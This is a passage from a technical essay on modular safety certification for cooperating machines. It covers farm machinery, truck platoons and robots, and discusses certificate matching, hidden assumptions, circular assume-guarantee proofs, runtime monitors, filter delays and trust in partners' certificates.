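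When machines connect in the field, an assumption missing from a certificate is usually more dangerous than a missing guarantee. If the tractor's certificate lacks a guarantee that the baler requires, the match fails and the baler falls back to a lower guarantee. But if the certificate omits a necessary assumption, the match succeeds and the baler relies on a guarantee that may be false.

### Common terms and simpler components

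One reply is that manufacturers write their conditions in common terms. Fraunhofer IESE's *Safety Engineering Lifecycle with ConSerts* proposes that standards organisations or similar bodies define these terms. A tractor manufacturer can then read in the standard what implements are likely to require, which largely answers the point about guesses. Spiegel and colleagues also report that developers once built a large tool in about one person-week, mostly from existing components, because the components had to conform to common requirements.

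A standard cannot answer the main objection, because its writers can miss assumptions too. If the standard has no term for the slope of a field, neither manufacturer can put a slope limit in a certificate. The writers could add the term after an accident, but machines already in use would still have the old certificates. Reissuing only the baler's certificate, with a slope limit as a requirement, would be safe because older tractors would no longer match it. Reissuing only the tractor's certificate would also work if the tractor could measure the slope itself.

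A shared scale of integrity levels has a similar weakness. Graydon and Bate point out that standards typically let developers and assessors agree on their own means of compliance, so the level does not show what work a supplier did. They consider ASIL flawed but usable within one organisation, where engineers tend to use the same kinds of evidence for the same level. When a tractor and a baler come from different manufacturers, the manufacturers lack that common practice. *CUBICS* (2026) instead proposes guarantees with a degree of belief for each situation, but leaves combining them across components to future work.

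Another approach is to rely on fewer components. A safety kernel is a simple, independent mechanism that prevents the worst consequences when the rest of the system fails. *Deriving Safety Contracts to Support Architecture Design of Safety Critical Systems*, by Sljivo, Jaradat and colleagues, applies the idea to the aircraft wheel brakes from the earlier contract example. The brakes must respond within 10 ms, but their timing analysis holds for only one processor platform and compiler.

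The kernel is a timer that starts when the pedal signals arrive. If no braking command follows within 9 ms, the kernel activates the emergency brake within another 1 ms. This makes late commands from the normal system less dangerous, so the normal system's timing needs less stringent evidence.

The kernel's contract lists no assumptions, which is hard to accept. Sljivo and colleagues treat the kernel as part of a software component, and by Graydon and Bate's reasoning its response time must also depend on the processor and compiler. There is also no margin, so a timer that ran 1% slow would exceed the 10 ms limit. A wider contract assumes "sufficient independence" of the kernel and emergency brake from the normal and alternate braking systems, but this assumption could fail in many ways that are easy to overlook, such as through a shared power supply or clock. Sljivo and colleagues accept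 that they can check a contract's completeness only against a particular analysis, such as a fault tree, which may itself be incomplete.

A kernel still makes the problem smaller. Suppose a tractor has a separate controller that applies the brakes whenever the wheels turn without permission. The baler then has to rely on this controller and the brakes to prevent self-acceleration at a standstill, but not on the tractor's engine software. Engineers can search a small controller for hidden assumptions much more thoroughly than they can search the engine software. They can also update the engine software without repeating that search if they show that the update cannot interfere with the controller.

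### When no engineer is present

The remaining reply, Graydon and Bate's own, is to analyse safety in the actual system. When engineers qualify an instance, they check the stated assumptions, search for violations of unstated ones and consider whether the component introduces new hazards. When a baler and a tractor connect in a field, they can only check the stated assumptions.

Shaw gives an example of what is lost when experts are not on the spot. A chemical company installed a central control room with data from the whole plant, but found that it gave less control than expected. Experienced operators walking around the plant had been noticing problems by a new smell or a change in a sound, and the control room had no instruments for these. The software that compares certificates has the same limitation, because it can use only the information that someone chose beforehand to include.

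The manufacturers therefore have to do the analysis before they sell the machines, for a range of partners instead of a particular one. Graydon and Bate similarly suggest analysing example systems for product lines, chosen to represent the known variations. A baler's manufacturer could analyse and test the baler with the lightest and heaviest suitable tractors, the slowest permitted brakes and the busiest permitted network. It would also need to cover some combinations of these, since a light tractor on a busy network may behave worse than either test alone would show. McGeorge and Glomsrud note that assuring that a component's assumptions are complete takes strong knowledge of its technology, so each manufacturer has to do this for its own machine.

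When evidence covers a range of partners, the certificate must include each limit of that range, as a demand or as runtime evidence, so that a tractor outside the range fails the check. The assessor must judge whether the tested partners represent the range well enough, because no one will do so later. A safety kernel can give some protection against causes of hazards that the analysis missed.

Some assumptions will become apparent only in use. The FAA requires integrators who follow its guidance to report problems in service to both the component's developer and the certification authority, and later users must investigate that record before they reuse the component. Manufacturers of farm machinery would need a similar arrangement between companies, because a fault that appears in one pair of machines may affect every other pair that relies on the same guarantee. They would also need a way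 to replace or withdraw certificates on machines already in use. If a farmer reported that a tractor had crept forward on a steep slope, its manufacturer could add the missing slope limit for every tractor of that model.

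## Do matched guarantees make the whole safe?

A tractor and baler can be dangerous together even if the tractor meets every demand in the baler's certificate and both manufacturers' evidence is sound. Engineers write demands only for hazards they have found, and some hazards become visible only when they study both machines together. Somebody therefore has to argue separately that the combination is safe, even when the certificates match.

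### Hazards that cross no interface

In *Modular Certification* (2001), Rushby uses Concorde's tyres as an example. In normal operation, the tyres interact with the rest of the aircraft through the forces between wheel and runway and the heat they give off after the undercarriage retracts. Their designers therefore consider strength, durability, water on the runway, and the weight and speed of the aircraft. But a disintegrating tyre can also pierce the fuel tanks in the wing. No normal interface connects tyres to fuel tanks, and the same tyre might not pose this hazard on a different aircraft, so the tyre's manufacturer could not find the hazard by studying the tyre alone.

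Rushby concludes that modular certification in its most general form is infeasible. Interfaces describe how parts interact when they work, while much of certification concerns what happens when parts fail.

Rushby's *Composing Safe Systems* (2011) distinguishes interactions along a path that nobody anticipated from unexpected behaviour along a known path. His slides *Compositional Assurance* list the physical equipment under control, shared resources and faults as examples of overlooked and unintended interfaces. A tractor and baler, for instance, could interact through the crop. The baler might request more speed whenever the flow of crop drops, and the tractor might slow down whenever its engine is overloaded. More speed would bring in more crop and overload the engine, so the tractor would slow, the flow would drop and the baler would request more speed again. The pair could surge back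 and forth even though both machines met all their guarantees.

Aircraft engineers remove some unintended interactions by partitioning shared computers and networks. A faulty program can then affect the others only by supplying wrong data or doing its own job incorrectly. Rushby considers modular certification feasible for software under this restriction. Tractors and balers already have separate computers, but a heavy baler can still push the tractor downhill, which software partitioning cannot prevent.

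Matching demands with guarantees is thus only part of the safety argument. *Model-Based Compositional Reasoning for Complex Systems of Systems (SoS)* (Aiello, Rodes and colleagues, 2016) treats four claims separately: that the demands are satisfied, that the contexts are compatible, that components used side by side are compatible, and that everything is compatible across the whole system. A ConSert comparison directly addresses the first claim, but it addresses the other three only as far as engineers have turned them into conditions.

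### From guarantees to a safety goal

The top-level argument starts with a hazard analysis of the joint function. *Model-Based Engineering of Collaborative Embedded Systems* (Böhm, Broy and colleagues, 2021) describes two levels of analysis for a platoon. At group level, engineers ask how the platoon can fail. If it does not slow down enough, it can cause a mass collision, which is more severe than a single-vehicle collision. At role level, they ask how a failure of the leader or a follower affects the whole platoon. A manufacturer that considered only its own truck could underestimate the severity and choose too low an integrity level.

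Engineers then have to show that the guarantees, together with stated conditions *E* about the environment, imply the safety goal *S*:

(*G*₁ ∧ *G*₂ ∧ … ∧ *G*ₙ ∧ *E*) → *S*

Contract theory makes this step exact. Engineers combine the components' contracts into one and check whether it refines the contract for the whole, meaning it assumes no more and guarantees no less. According to *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026), the combined contract is the strongest one that a system satisfies if its components satisfy theirs individually. If this contract does not imply the safety goal, the suppliers' guarantees are too weak, even if they match.

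The platoon contracts in *Cooperative Safety Critical CPS Platooning in SafeCOP*, by Medawar, Scholle and Šljivo, show how this can happen. Every truck must have a maximum deceleration between 5 and 8 m/s², and while the radio link works well, a truck keeps at least 5 metres from the one in front. Suppose two trucks are travelling at 20 m/s, and the leader can brake at 8 m/s² but the follower at only 5 m/s². By the safe-distance formula that Reich and colleagues use, the follower needs a gap of 15 metres even with no reaction time. If both brake fully from 5 metres apart, the follower hits the leader, although both trucks are within the permitted range. A 5-metre gap would be safe at this speed only if the lower limit were raised to about 6.7 m/s², and higher still to allow for reaction time. Medawar and colleagues list only a subset of their contracts, so another one may exclude this pair.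 But checking that each truck is within the range would not reveal the problem, because it arises from the difference between the trucks.

Medawar and colleagues themselves call this kind of contract inherently incomplete. Whether a gap between vehicles is safe also depends on the weather, the road, the accuracy of the data and the physical properties of vehicles not yet on the market. Simulation can test part of the argument. In a three-vehicle simulation by Böhm and colleagues, a faulty distance sensor disturbed the gaps in the platoon. The simulated road was a straight, flat highway without tunnels, so the result provides little evidence about other roads.

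The implication must also hold when a component fails. Rushby's *Modular Certification* ranks guarantees by level, with level 0 for normal operation and higher numbers for worse conditions. If a component has an internal fault of level *i* and all its partners still give guarantees of level *i* or better, it must also give a guarantee of level *i* or better. This prevents a domino effect in which a fault in one truck weakens a second truck's guarantee, which then weakens the first truck's guarantee further.

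Rushby also recommends that no component let another control its progress. If a tractor's software waited for the baler to acknowledge every message, a failed baler could halt the software. The acknowledgements, though meant to make communication more reliable, would create a new way for failures to spread.

### Who answers for the joint function?

Someone has to do the calculation about the 5-metre gap and take responsibility for the result. The farm-machinery convention gives this job to the application's manufacturer, which here is the company that makes the baler. This works well where one machine commands the other, because the company that designs the commands is well placed to analyse what they could cause. It works less well for a platoon, because if every truck runs its own version of the platooning function, the convention makes every manufacturer responsible for the whole platoon.

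SafeCOP, a European research project that ran from 2016 to 2019, dealt with systems for which no single party has overall responsibility, such as boats that survey a harbour together. In *Safe Cooperating Cyber-Physical Systems using Wireless Communication*, Pop, Scholle and colleagues propose that each company add a module about the cooperative function to its own safety case. Company A's module covers its own system and those of companies B and C. A's engineers write it using their own evidence and whatever evidence B and C have made public, so B and C do not have to reveal trade secrets. The engineers turn B's public evidence into requirements for B's system, and Pop and colleagues call the result a "conditional safety case".

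So three truck manufacturers would write three modules about the same platoon. One company may find a hazard the others missed. But the modules may conflict, for example if A assumes that every truck brakes when the radio link fails, while B assumes that every truck holds its speed. Pop and colleagues plan to have software synchronise the systems' reactions in dangerous situations. That software can help only with conflicts its designers anticipated, and no company has the job of comparing the three hazard analyses.

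Böhm and colleagues propose settling such questions before anyone builds a product. A designer specifies the group's purpose, its roles, the permitted combinations and the limits on the environment. Safety engineers analyse the group's hazards, use fault trees to find their causes, and assign the resulting safety requirements to the roles. The designer then writes the requirements as contracts that engineers can verify. The finished specification becomes the standard that manufacturers must meet for their trucks to join a platoon.

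Under this scheme, experts do the joint hazard analysis once and everybody can read it. They could also have discovered the conflict over lost radio links while drafting the standard. But the specification covers only the combinations its writers foresaw, and an organisation that publishes a standard may not accept responsibility for the products. AEF, for example, leaves that responsibility to the manufacturers.

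In a factory, a person can take responsibility each time the machines change. Böhm and colleagues describe AutoSafety, a tool that assembles the modular safety cases of a robot, a conveyor and other equipment for a safety engineer to approve. In their example, the robot could cause a shearing injury while an operator loads parts. This risk requires Performance Level e, the highest, which the robot's protective cover provides. The conveyor could squeeze somebody if the belt gets caught. That risk requires only level b, and a light curtain provides the higher level d. The software compares the required and provided levels, but a human remains responsible under European machinery law. This arrangement works for a production line, which can wait for approval, but not for trucks joining a platoon at speed.

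These arrangements work better together. A group specification can provide the joint hazard analysis, while a module in each manufacturer's safety case shows that its product fulfils its role and adds no hazard of its own. Neither document establishes who must act when an accident shows that the specification was wrong. The farm-machinery convention names a company to do this, and a platooning standard would need a similar rule, such as making the leading truck's manufacturer responsible.

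### When two sources fail together

A joint function may use two sources of the same information so that it can tolerate the failure of one. Suppose the baler checks that it is away from housing using one position from the tractor and another from the operator's terminal. The check fails dangerously only if both positions are wrong. Let each be wrong with a probability of 0.001 on a given job. If the two failures are independent, the probability of both is

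0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

Now suppose that 5% of each source's failures have a cause that makes both fail. The probability becomes

0.05 × 0.001 + (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.00005

This is about 50 times higher, and nearly all of it comes from the shared causes. Even if only 0.1% of failures were shared, the probability would be double the figure for independent sources.

Shared causes also limit how much a manufacturer gains from better components. If both sources failed ten times less often and the shared proportion stayed at 5%, the probability that both fail together would fall by a factor of about 10, compared with 100 for independent sources. A third source would hardly help if the same causes affected it too.

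Each supplier's figure of 0.001 can be correct, because independence is a property of the pair. A ConSert can therefore include independence as runtime evidence. If *x* and *y* mean that the two sources meet their demands, and *i* means that they are independent, the condition is

*x* ∧ *y* ∧ *i*

To evaluate *i*, the systems can trace each service back through the services it uses and compare the two lists. For the baler, the lists might be:

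- tractor's position → tractor's satellite receiver → correction service K
- terminal's position → terminal's satellite receiver → correction service K

Both lists include correction service K, which sends data that make satellite positions more accurate. If K sends wrong data, both positions may be wrong, so *i* is false and the baler must use a lower guarantee.

The trace can find only elements that the suppliers have listed. Both receivers might contain the same chip or the same faulty software library under different product names. Both might draw power from the tractor's battery, or lose their signal under the same trees. The baler may also compare both positions with the same outdated map, so two correct positions would lead to the same wrong answer. An extension of ConSerts covers applications that share hardware, which would reveal some of these links. Engineers have to look for the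 others at design time, and might require sources that use different technologies.

Rushby gives an example of a shared cause that is especially easy to miss. In a self-checking pair, two identical processors do the same calculation, and a checker shuts them down if their results differ. A distributor passes the input to both. Rushby used a model checker, a program that searches a design for cases that violate a stated property, to find the assumptions under which the pair works. He found that two healthy processors can agree on a wrong result.

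Suppose the processors decide whether there is an obstacle within 5 metres, and the true distance is 3 metres. A faulty distributor sends 7 metres to one processor and 9 metres to the other. Both correctly calculate that nothing is within 5 metres, so the checker finds no difference. Rushby's remedy is to have the checker compare the inputs too. This fails if the distributor sends the same wrong distance to both processors. The distributor may be just a solder joint between two wires, which suppliers are unlikely to include in a list of services.

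### Guarantees that depend on each other

One of SafeCOP's demonstrations was to be a pair of robots that move a hospital bed together. Suppose robot A guarantees to stay at or below 1 m/s if robot B does, and B gives the same guarantee about A. If *p* means that A keeps to the limit and *q* means that B does, the contracts are

A: *q* → *p*

B: *p* → *q*

It is tempting to conclude that both robots keep to the limit, but the contracts also allow another outcome:

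| A keeps to 1 m/s | B keeps to 1 m/s | A's contract | B's contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | satisfied | satisfied |
| yes | no | satisfied | violated |
| no | yes | violated | satisfied |
| no | no | satisfied | satisfied |

If both robots drive down a corridor at 2 m/s, neither has violated its contract. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* gives a formula for combining contracts that leads to the same result. Applied to the robots, it gives a combined contract whose assumption excludes exactly the last row of the table, where both robots are too fast. The combination is therefore safe only if somebody else prevents that case.

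Such circles occur in real designs. In the Time-Triggered Architecture, a network for safety-critical systems, engineers verify clock synchronisation using assumptions about how the network tracks its members, and verify the tracking using assumptions about synchronisation. Rushby warns that such reasoning can be unsound.

Engineers can repair the inference by ordering the promises in time. Divide time into steps, and let the robots promise the following:

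- A: if B has kept to the limit at every step before *t*, A keeps to it at step *t*.
- B: if A has kept to the limit at every step before *t*, B keeps to it at step *t*.

Suppose also that both robots are standing still at step 0, so both keep to the limit. Each promise then applies at step 1, so both robots keep to the limit there too. By induction, the same holds at every later step. Neither robot can be the first to exceed the limit without violating its contract, and the two cannot first exceed it at the same step without both violating theirs.

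*The circular compositional proof* uses the same delay to verify part of a processor, where each result depends on earlier results. To prove one property at time *t*, the engineer assumes the other only up to time *t* − 1. Ken McMillan developed a general rule for circular proofs. In *Formal Verification of McMillan's Compositional Assume-Guarantee Rule*, Rushby (2001) used a computer to verify that the rule is sound.

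The inference holds only if the initial condition is met. If somebody switched on the safety function while both robots were moving at 2 m/s, neither promise would require them to slow down. A tractor and baler connect at a standstill, so their manufacturers can easily establish the initial condition. A truck that joins a moving platoon has to reach a safe speed and distance before it relies on the other trucks' promises.

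The new promises are also harder to keep. Robot A must now stay within the limit for one step after B exceeds it, even if B is pulling on the same bed. A's manufacturer needs evidence that the robot's brakes and motors can do this.

Continuous time has no next step, so the proof needs another kind of delay. *Contract-Based Design for Hybrid Dynamical Systems and Invariance Properties* (2024) distinguishes weak from strong satisfaction of a contract. Under weak satisfaction, a component has to keep its guarantee only while its assumption holds. This is enough for a chain, in which each component depends only on earlier ones, but generally not for a loop. Strong satisfaction requires the guarantee to last a little longer than the assumption.

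*Compositional Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Tasks via Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2022) calls this extra time δ, and its proof proceeds in intervals whose length is the smallest δ of any component. If A can keep its guarantee for 50 ms after B fails, and B can keep its own for 20 ms after A fails, the proof covers the first 20 ms, then the next 20 ms, and so on without end.

The proof may stop short if δ shrinks over time. If δ started at 100 ms and halved at each step, the intervals would never add up to more than 200 ms. Whether the proof can continue past that moment depends on the form of the guarantee. If the robots' speed changes smoothly and is at most 1 m/s until then, it is also at most 1 m/s at 200 ms, and a new interval can start. But if the guarantee is "below 1 m/s", the speed could reach exactly 1 m/s at 200 ms and break it. *Controller Synthesis of Collaborative Signal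 Temporal Logic Tasks for Multi-Agent Systems* (2023) uses guarantees of this second kind, which exclude the limit itself, so it requires the same δ at all times.

A ConSert cannot express this induction, because its Boolean functions relate conditions at a single moment. If the robots' guarantees depended only on each other, their functions would be

*g*<sub>A</sub> = *g*<sub>B</sub>

*g*<sub>B</sub> = *g*<sub>A</sub>

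These equations have two solutions: both guarantees are true, or both are false. If the software treated unknown values as false, both guarantees would stay false and the robots would never start. If it treated them as true, each guarantee would keep the other true with no evidence for either. The matching procedure from Fraunhofer IESE avoids this by rejecting systems that need each other's guarantees, so each guarantee ultimately depends on evidence outside the chain of guarantees.

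The robots' manufacturers can still use the time-ordered proof at design time, for example in a group specification. Each robot could then measure its partner's speed itself and slow down within a fixed time if the partner goes too fast. The measurement is runtime evidence, so neither certificate needs to demand the other robot's guarantee, and the graph has no cycle. The certificates would also need a condition that both robots are standing still when the joint function starts.

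## What must be shown about the checks made in operation?

A person makes the final check on an ordinary product before release, but when systems join in the field, software in the machines makes it. The safety case therefore also has to cover that software, the measurements it uses and the messages it receives, because even sound certificates do not help if the machines evaluate them wrongly.

### The two checks, step by step

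The composition check runs when systems connect or when somebody rearranges them. The software adds the systems one at a time, following the matching procedure described earlier. Fraunhofer IESE's *Composition Time* represents the result as a graph with arrows from each system that gives a guarantee to the systems that demand it. The graph cannot contain a cycle, because a new system can depend only on systems already added. In the robot cell, the order is laser scanner, workspace, robot arm and then the application that picks parts from boxes.

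Passing this check means only that the systems can work together safely in principle. The scanner may be able to guarantee a clear zone, but somebody may be standing in it right now. The evaluation check therefore repeats for as long as the systems cooperate. Each system has a monitor, a small program generated from its ConSert, that goes through the same cycle each time:

1. Collect the latest local measurements and the guarantees that partners have sent.
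2. Convert each of them to true or false, counting unknown values as false.
3. Take a majority vote over the last few samples of each.
4. Evaluate the Boolean function for each guarantee.
5. Send the guarantees that hold to the systems that depend on them.

Results move up the graph, starting with the systems that have no demands. If somebody enters the scanner's outer zone, the scanner withdraws its guarantee for that zone but keeps the one for the inner zone. The workspace can then guarantee only a shorter free time, so the robot's condition for full speed no longer holds, and the application processes fewer parts per hour.

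The Boolean functions cannot change during operation, because the manufacturer compiles them into the monitor. If a technician replaces the scanner with another model, the composition check has to run again. The safety case must show that nobody can skip this check.

### What the safety case must show about the monitor

Reich and colleagues require a monitor to have the same integrity as the hazard it helps to prevent. In their truck platoon that is ASIL D. A manufacturer has to support at least five claims about the monitor:

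| Claim | What happens if it is false | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The code computes the certificate's functions | The monitor gives a guarantee whose conditions are false | Code review, tests of all input combinations |
| The measurements are valid | A wrong reading makes a condition true | Sensor diagnostics, comparison with a second source |
| Unknown values count as false | A disconnected sensor's last good value stays in force | Tests that disconnect each source |
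| Messages are fresh | A machine relies on a guarantee that its partner has withdrawn | Tests with late, repeated and lost messages |
| The result arrives in time | The machine reacts too late | Worst-case timing analysis of the whole chain |

The code is short enough to review by hand. Fraunhofer IESE's generator writes about 150 fixed lines of Rust plus about 10 for each element of the ConSert, so a ConSert with 30 elements would need about 450 lines. Engineers can also test the logic with every combination of inputs. The guarantee about the far zone has three inputs, so there are eight combinations. Even 20 inputs have only about a million, which a computer can test quickly. Thresholds need their own tests, for example with an approach speed of exactly 2 m/s.

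Reviewing the monitor's source code cannot rule out errors introduced when it is compiled. Fraunhofer IESE's 2022 manual says that the compilation steps cannot yet be validated. It refers to Ferrocene, then a long-term project to create a verified Rust compiler, and to plans for verifying the outside libraries that the monitor uses. Engineers could rely less on the compiler by running the complete logic test on the compiled program in the target processor. This test could still miss errors that appear only with particular timing.

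*Live in ConSerts* (2021) evaluates the generated monitors on a robot-assisted manufacturing task. A separate benchmark, in Fraunhofer IESE's *Evaluation Time*, used a board with a 64 MHz processor and 256 kB of memory, and a majority filter of depth three. Safety-critical products do not use this board, but their chips have similar speed and memory. The researchers set every input to false and joined them with an OR gate, so the program had to examine all of them. At ten evaluations a second, such a processor has 6.4 million cycles per evaluation, so the logic itself is unlikely to cause much delay. However, the straight line the researchers fitted to their measurements describes typical times, and a safety case needs an upper limit that includes interruptions by other programs.

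It is harder to show that the measurements are valid, because the monitor receives only the numbers. In the truck platoon, the leader determines its speed from both its wheels and its engine, and it guarantees an error of at most 2 km/h only while both methods are working properly. Bad readings can also have causes outside the machine. *Dynamic Safety Certification for Collaborative Embedded Systems at Runtime* (Möhrle, 2020) gives the example of a welding machine that makes the light sensors guiding a nearby machine fail. A label on the welding machine is supposed to alert people to this danger, but the monitor cannot read it, so the safety argument depends on whoever arranges the factory floor heeding the label.

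Missing values are easier to handle. The benchmark code resets every property to "unknown" after each sample, so if a sensor stops sending data, its property counts as false from the next sample onwards. But Fraunhofer IESE's example for the Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used software platform for robots, ignores failures to store a new reading. These can happen when two parts of the program access the data at the same time. The manual suggests retrying a limited number of times and warns that this version of ROS is unsuitable for safety-critical use. The example also contains a constant speed of 5 m/s where the sensor reading belongs. If a developer left in a placeholder of 1 m/s, the condition "approaching at no more than 2 m/s" would always be true.

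Correct readings can also mislead if they come from different moments. Suppose the robot cell has two open sides and a person walks from side one to side two. The monitor may read side two while the person is still at side one, and then read side one after the person has left it. Both sides are correctly reported as clear, although they were never clear at the same time. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (2026), which deals with checking proofs during operation, describes the same difficulty in an electronic circuit. Checking each gate in turn does not show that all the gates were correct at once, unless the values stayed stable in between. A guarantee of free time provides this stability because, unlike a bare "zone clear", it covers a period after the reading.

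### Where the delay enters the argument

The majority vote keeps one bad reading from stopping the machine, but it also delays the response to a real loss. Fraunhofer IESE's ROS example takes ten samples a second. With a filter of depth three, the worst case is a condition that becomes false just after a sample:

| Time since the condition became false | Last three samples | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | true, true, true | true |
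| 0.1 s | true, true, false | true |
| 0.2 s | true, false, false | false |

The loss can go unnoticed for 0.2 seconds, during which a vehicle at 25 m/s travels 5 metres. For a filter of odd depth *n* and *f* samples per second, the longest delay is

(*n* + 1) / 2*f*

A filter of depth five would take up to 0.3 seconds, or 7.5 metres.

Some recurring losses never change the result of the vote. For example, if a loose cable makes every third sample false, each group of three still contains two true samples. Where short interruptions are dangerous, one false sample should be enough to withdraw the guarantee.

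In the platoon, the delay should be included in the reaction time ρ of the safe-distance formula. Reich and colleagues divide that time into the follower's computation time and the communication delay, and use "communication delay below 300 ms" as runtime evidence. If communication takes the full 0.3 seconds and computation takes another 0.2, ρ is 0.5 seconds. With both trucks at 25 m/s, and the acceleration of 1 m/s² and decelerations of 5 and 6 m/s² used earlier, the safe distance is 25.6 metres.

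Suppose the radio link fails just as the leader brakes. The follower's monitor may need a further 0.2 seconds to withdraw the guarantee, so ρ rises to 0.7 seconds and the safe distance to 31.7 metres. The increase is 6.1 metres instead of 5 because the formula allows for a follower that is still accelerating.

Delays add up along the graph, since each monitor also filters the guarantees it receives. If the leader's speed measurement fails, the leader's monitor may take 0.2 seconds to react, the message up to 0.3 seconds to arrive, and the follower's monitor another 0.2 seconds to accept the change. The follower could travel 17.5 metres in that time.

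The robot cell has less time to spare. In the earlier calculation, the workspace could guarantee 0.68 seconds of free time and the robot demanded 0.5 seconds at slow speed. The manual's list of delays for the cell includes the scanner's response, the network and the robot's electrical response, but not the filter. Subtracting 0.2 seconds for a single filter leaves 0.48 seconds, which is too short even for slow speed. At 100 samples a second, the same filter takes only 0.02 seconds, which leaves 0.66 seconds.

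To apply a limit such as 300 ms, the receiver must also know how old a message is. A time stamp shows this correctly only if the clocks agree. If the follower's clock is 100 ms behind the leader's, a message that is 350 ms old appears 250 ms old and passes. The follower can avoid this by sending a numbered request and timing the matching reply on its own clock. If the leader fills in current values when it answers, the reply cannot be older than the measured time.

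### Why should a machine believe its partner?

A baler that receives the message "self-acceleration at a standstill prevented, AgPL d" must be able to identify who vouches for it. Schneider and colleagues propose that a Digital Dependability Identity record how far others should trust its issuer. The baler then needs a list of acceptable issuers and the claims each may certify, because a laboratory that is competent to test messages may know nothing about brakes.

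In the working scheme that AEF runs for TIM, a valid certificate establishes conformance but contains no safety guarantee with an integrity level. An AEF test laboratory first tests the product with development certificates. A second certification, which the manufacturer may carry out itself, covers the final software with its production certificates. AEF also had a reference library written for the authentication step. Members can use it instead of each writing their own, but a flaw in it could affect several brands at once.

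Cryptography could protect a ConSert in the same way. It would detect some problems and leave others to assessors and engineers:

| Problem | Would cryptography detect it? | What else is necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody forged or edited the certificate | Yes, with the issuer's signature | Protection of the issuer's signing key |
| Somebody copied the certificate to another machine | Yes, if the machine must prove that it holds a matching secret key | Secure storage for that key |
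| Somebody altered the machine's software | Only if the machine also verifies its software at each start | An assessment of which software versions the certificate covers |
| The issuer lacks authority for this claim | Only if the receiver has a list of issuers and their permitted claims | Somebody to decide who belongs on the list |
| The guarantee is wrong | No | Assessment of the safety argument |
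| A sensor receives false signals | Not by checking the certificate | Protection of the sensor's signals, or a second source |

Altered software is a realistic danger for tractors, because an owner might install modified engine software to get more power. The tractor would keep its certificate and secret key, so a baler that checked only those would accept it, even though nobody had assessed the new software. The manufacturer can prevent this by having the controller check the software's signature at each start and release the key only if the signature is valid.

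Since the safety argument now depends on security, it must include that dependence explicitly. Warg and Skoglund (2019), in *Argument Patterns for Multi-Concern Assurance of Connected Automated Driving Systems*, show how to do this for a positioning unit that tells a car where it is. The safety goal, that automated driving starts only on certified roads, depends on a security goal of protection against spoofing (false signals that imitate real ones). Warg and Skoglund draw this dependence in the GSN diagram and repeat it as they break both goals down into more detailed requirements. They applied the pattern to a positioning unit demonstrated on model cars, using a hypothetical motorway autopilot as the application.

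The baler's location check depends on security in the same way. False satellite signals could make the baler accept too low an integrity level, just as an outdated map could, even if every certificate and message was authentic.

A certificate can also be authentic but wrong. If the assessor mistakenly overlooked a slope limit, for example, the signature is still valid, and every tractor of that model passes the check. Schneider and colleagues propose a central registry of Digital Dependability Identities, with a copy stored in each machine. The registry could list certificates that an issuer has withdrawn, but a baler without a mobile connection could not consult it. An expiry date would limit how long the baler relied on a withdrawn certificate.

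### Estimates instead of true or false

A Boolean check discards the uncertainty in its inputs. Suppose a function needs three robots, and the monitor counts a robot as working if the probability that it works is at least 95%. If each robot is exactly at 95% and failures are independent, the monitor reports that all three work, although the probability of that is only 0.95³, or about 86%. *CUBICS* points out that the circumstances can be uncertain too. For example, a monitor may be unable to determine for sure whether it is raining, even when a guarantee depends on it.

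In *Computational Intelligence for Safety Assurance of Cooperative Systems of Systems*, Kabir and Papadopoulos (2020) combine models built at design time with estimates made during operation. Engineers give each system a software agent that contains models of how the system can fail. In operation, the agent detects events, diagnoses their causes and exchanges results with the agents of other systems. The models can be fault trees or ConSerts, but their example uses a Bayesian network, which links uncertain states through probabilities.

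In the example, three robots in a production cell drill a hole, insert a screw and tighten it. Each robot has tools for all three tasks but does one at a time. The network reports one of three results: the current arrangement works, the robots must swap tasks, or no arrangement can work and production must stop. Production must stop, for instance, if two robots can only tighten, because the third would have to do both of the other tasks.

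The network gives the right answer in all six hypothetical scenarios that Kabir and Papadopoulos report, but this is weak evidence for the method. Each of the three robots can have any of eight combinations of working tools, and there are six ways to assign the tasks, so there are 8³ × 6 = 3,072 cases, and a computer could test them all. The scenarios also specify exactly which tools work, so a Boolean function could have given the same answers, and the tests do not show how the network handles uncertainty. Finally, the tests check whether the cell can finish a workpiece, and a cell that can do so could still injure somebody.

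The agents are also meant to monitor whether their models still match reality, and to suspend certification if the models do not. Kabir and Papadopoulos are exploring machine learning to repair such models during operation. That would help with causes of failure that engineers had overlooked, but the machines would then rely on an argument that no assessor had reviewed.

Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, update the confidence in individual claims of a safety case. Subjective Logic divides an opinion about a claim into belief *b*, disbelief *d* and uncertainty *u*, which add up to 1. With *r* favourable and *s* unfavourable observations,

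*b* = *r* / (*r* + *s* + 2)

*d* = *s* / (*r* + *s* + 2)

*u* = 2 / (*r* + *s* + 2)

Herd and Heinemann's example is software that detects traffic cones at roadworks. In design-time tests it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, so belief is 0.956, disbelief 0.043 and uncertainty 0.001. If engineers kept adding to these counts, ten further misses in a row would lower belief only to 0.952, because the old successes outweigh them. Herd and Heinemann therefore use a rule that raises confidence gradually while there are no violations and lowers it at once when one occurs.

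The demonstration used a driving simulator, which supplies the true positions of the cones. The monitor counts missed cones by comparing the software's detections with these positions. A car on a real road doesn't have them and would need another way to discover what it missed. The method also assumes that successive groups of observations are independent, although a car passing one set of roadworks may miss many cones for the same reason.

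Engineers still have to decide what a machine does when its confidence estimate falls. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* proposes attaching a minimum confidence, such as 0.95, to a goal in the safety case and reopening the goal if confidence falls below it. This part is only a design so far, though the researchers did carry out the design-time phase for a robot that inspects a nuclear store. Passing such estimates between companies is harder still, and *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* calls for stronger theories of how guarantees combine when perception is probabilistic.

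### Reassembling the argument during operation

Machines that use the dynamic modular safety cases mentioned earlier put together a new safety case whenever they rearrange themselves. *Design-time Specification of Dynamic Modular Safety Cases in Support of Run-Time Safety* (Mirzaei, Cârlan and colleagues, 2022) starts from services, such as measuring distance or detecting obstacles. At design time, engineers write a safety case module for each basic service. For each combined service, they write a template whose away goals have no fixed target. When the system changes, software points these away goals at the modules of the services now in use, then checks whether each module guarantees what the one above it assumes.

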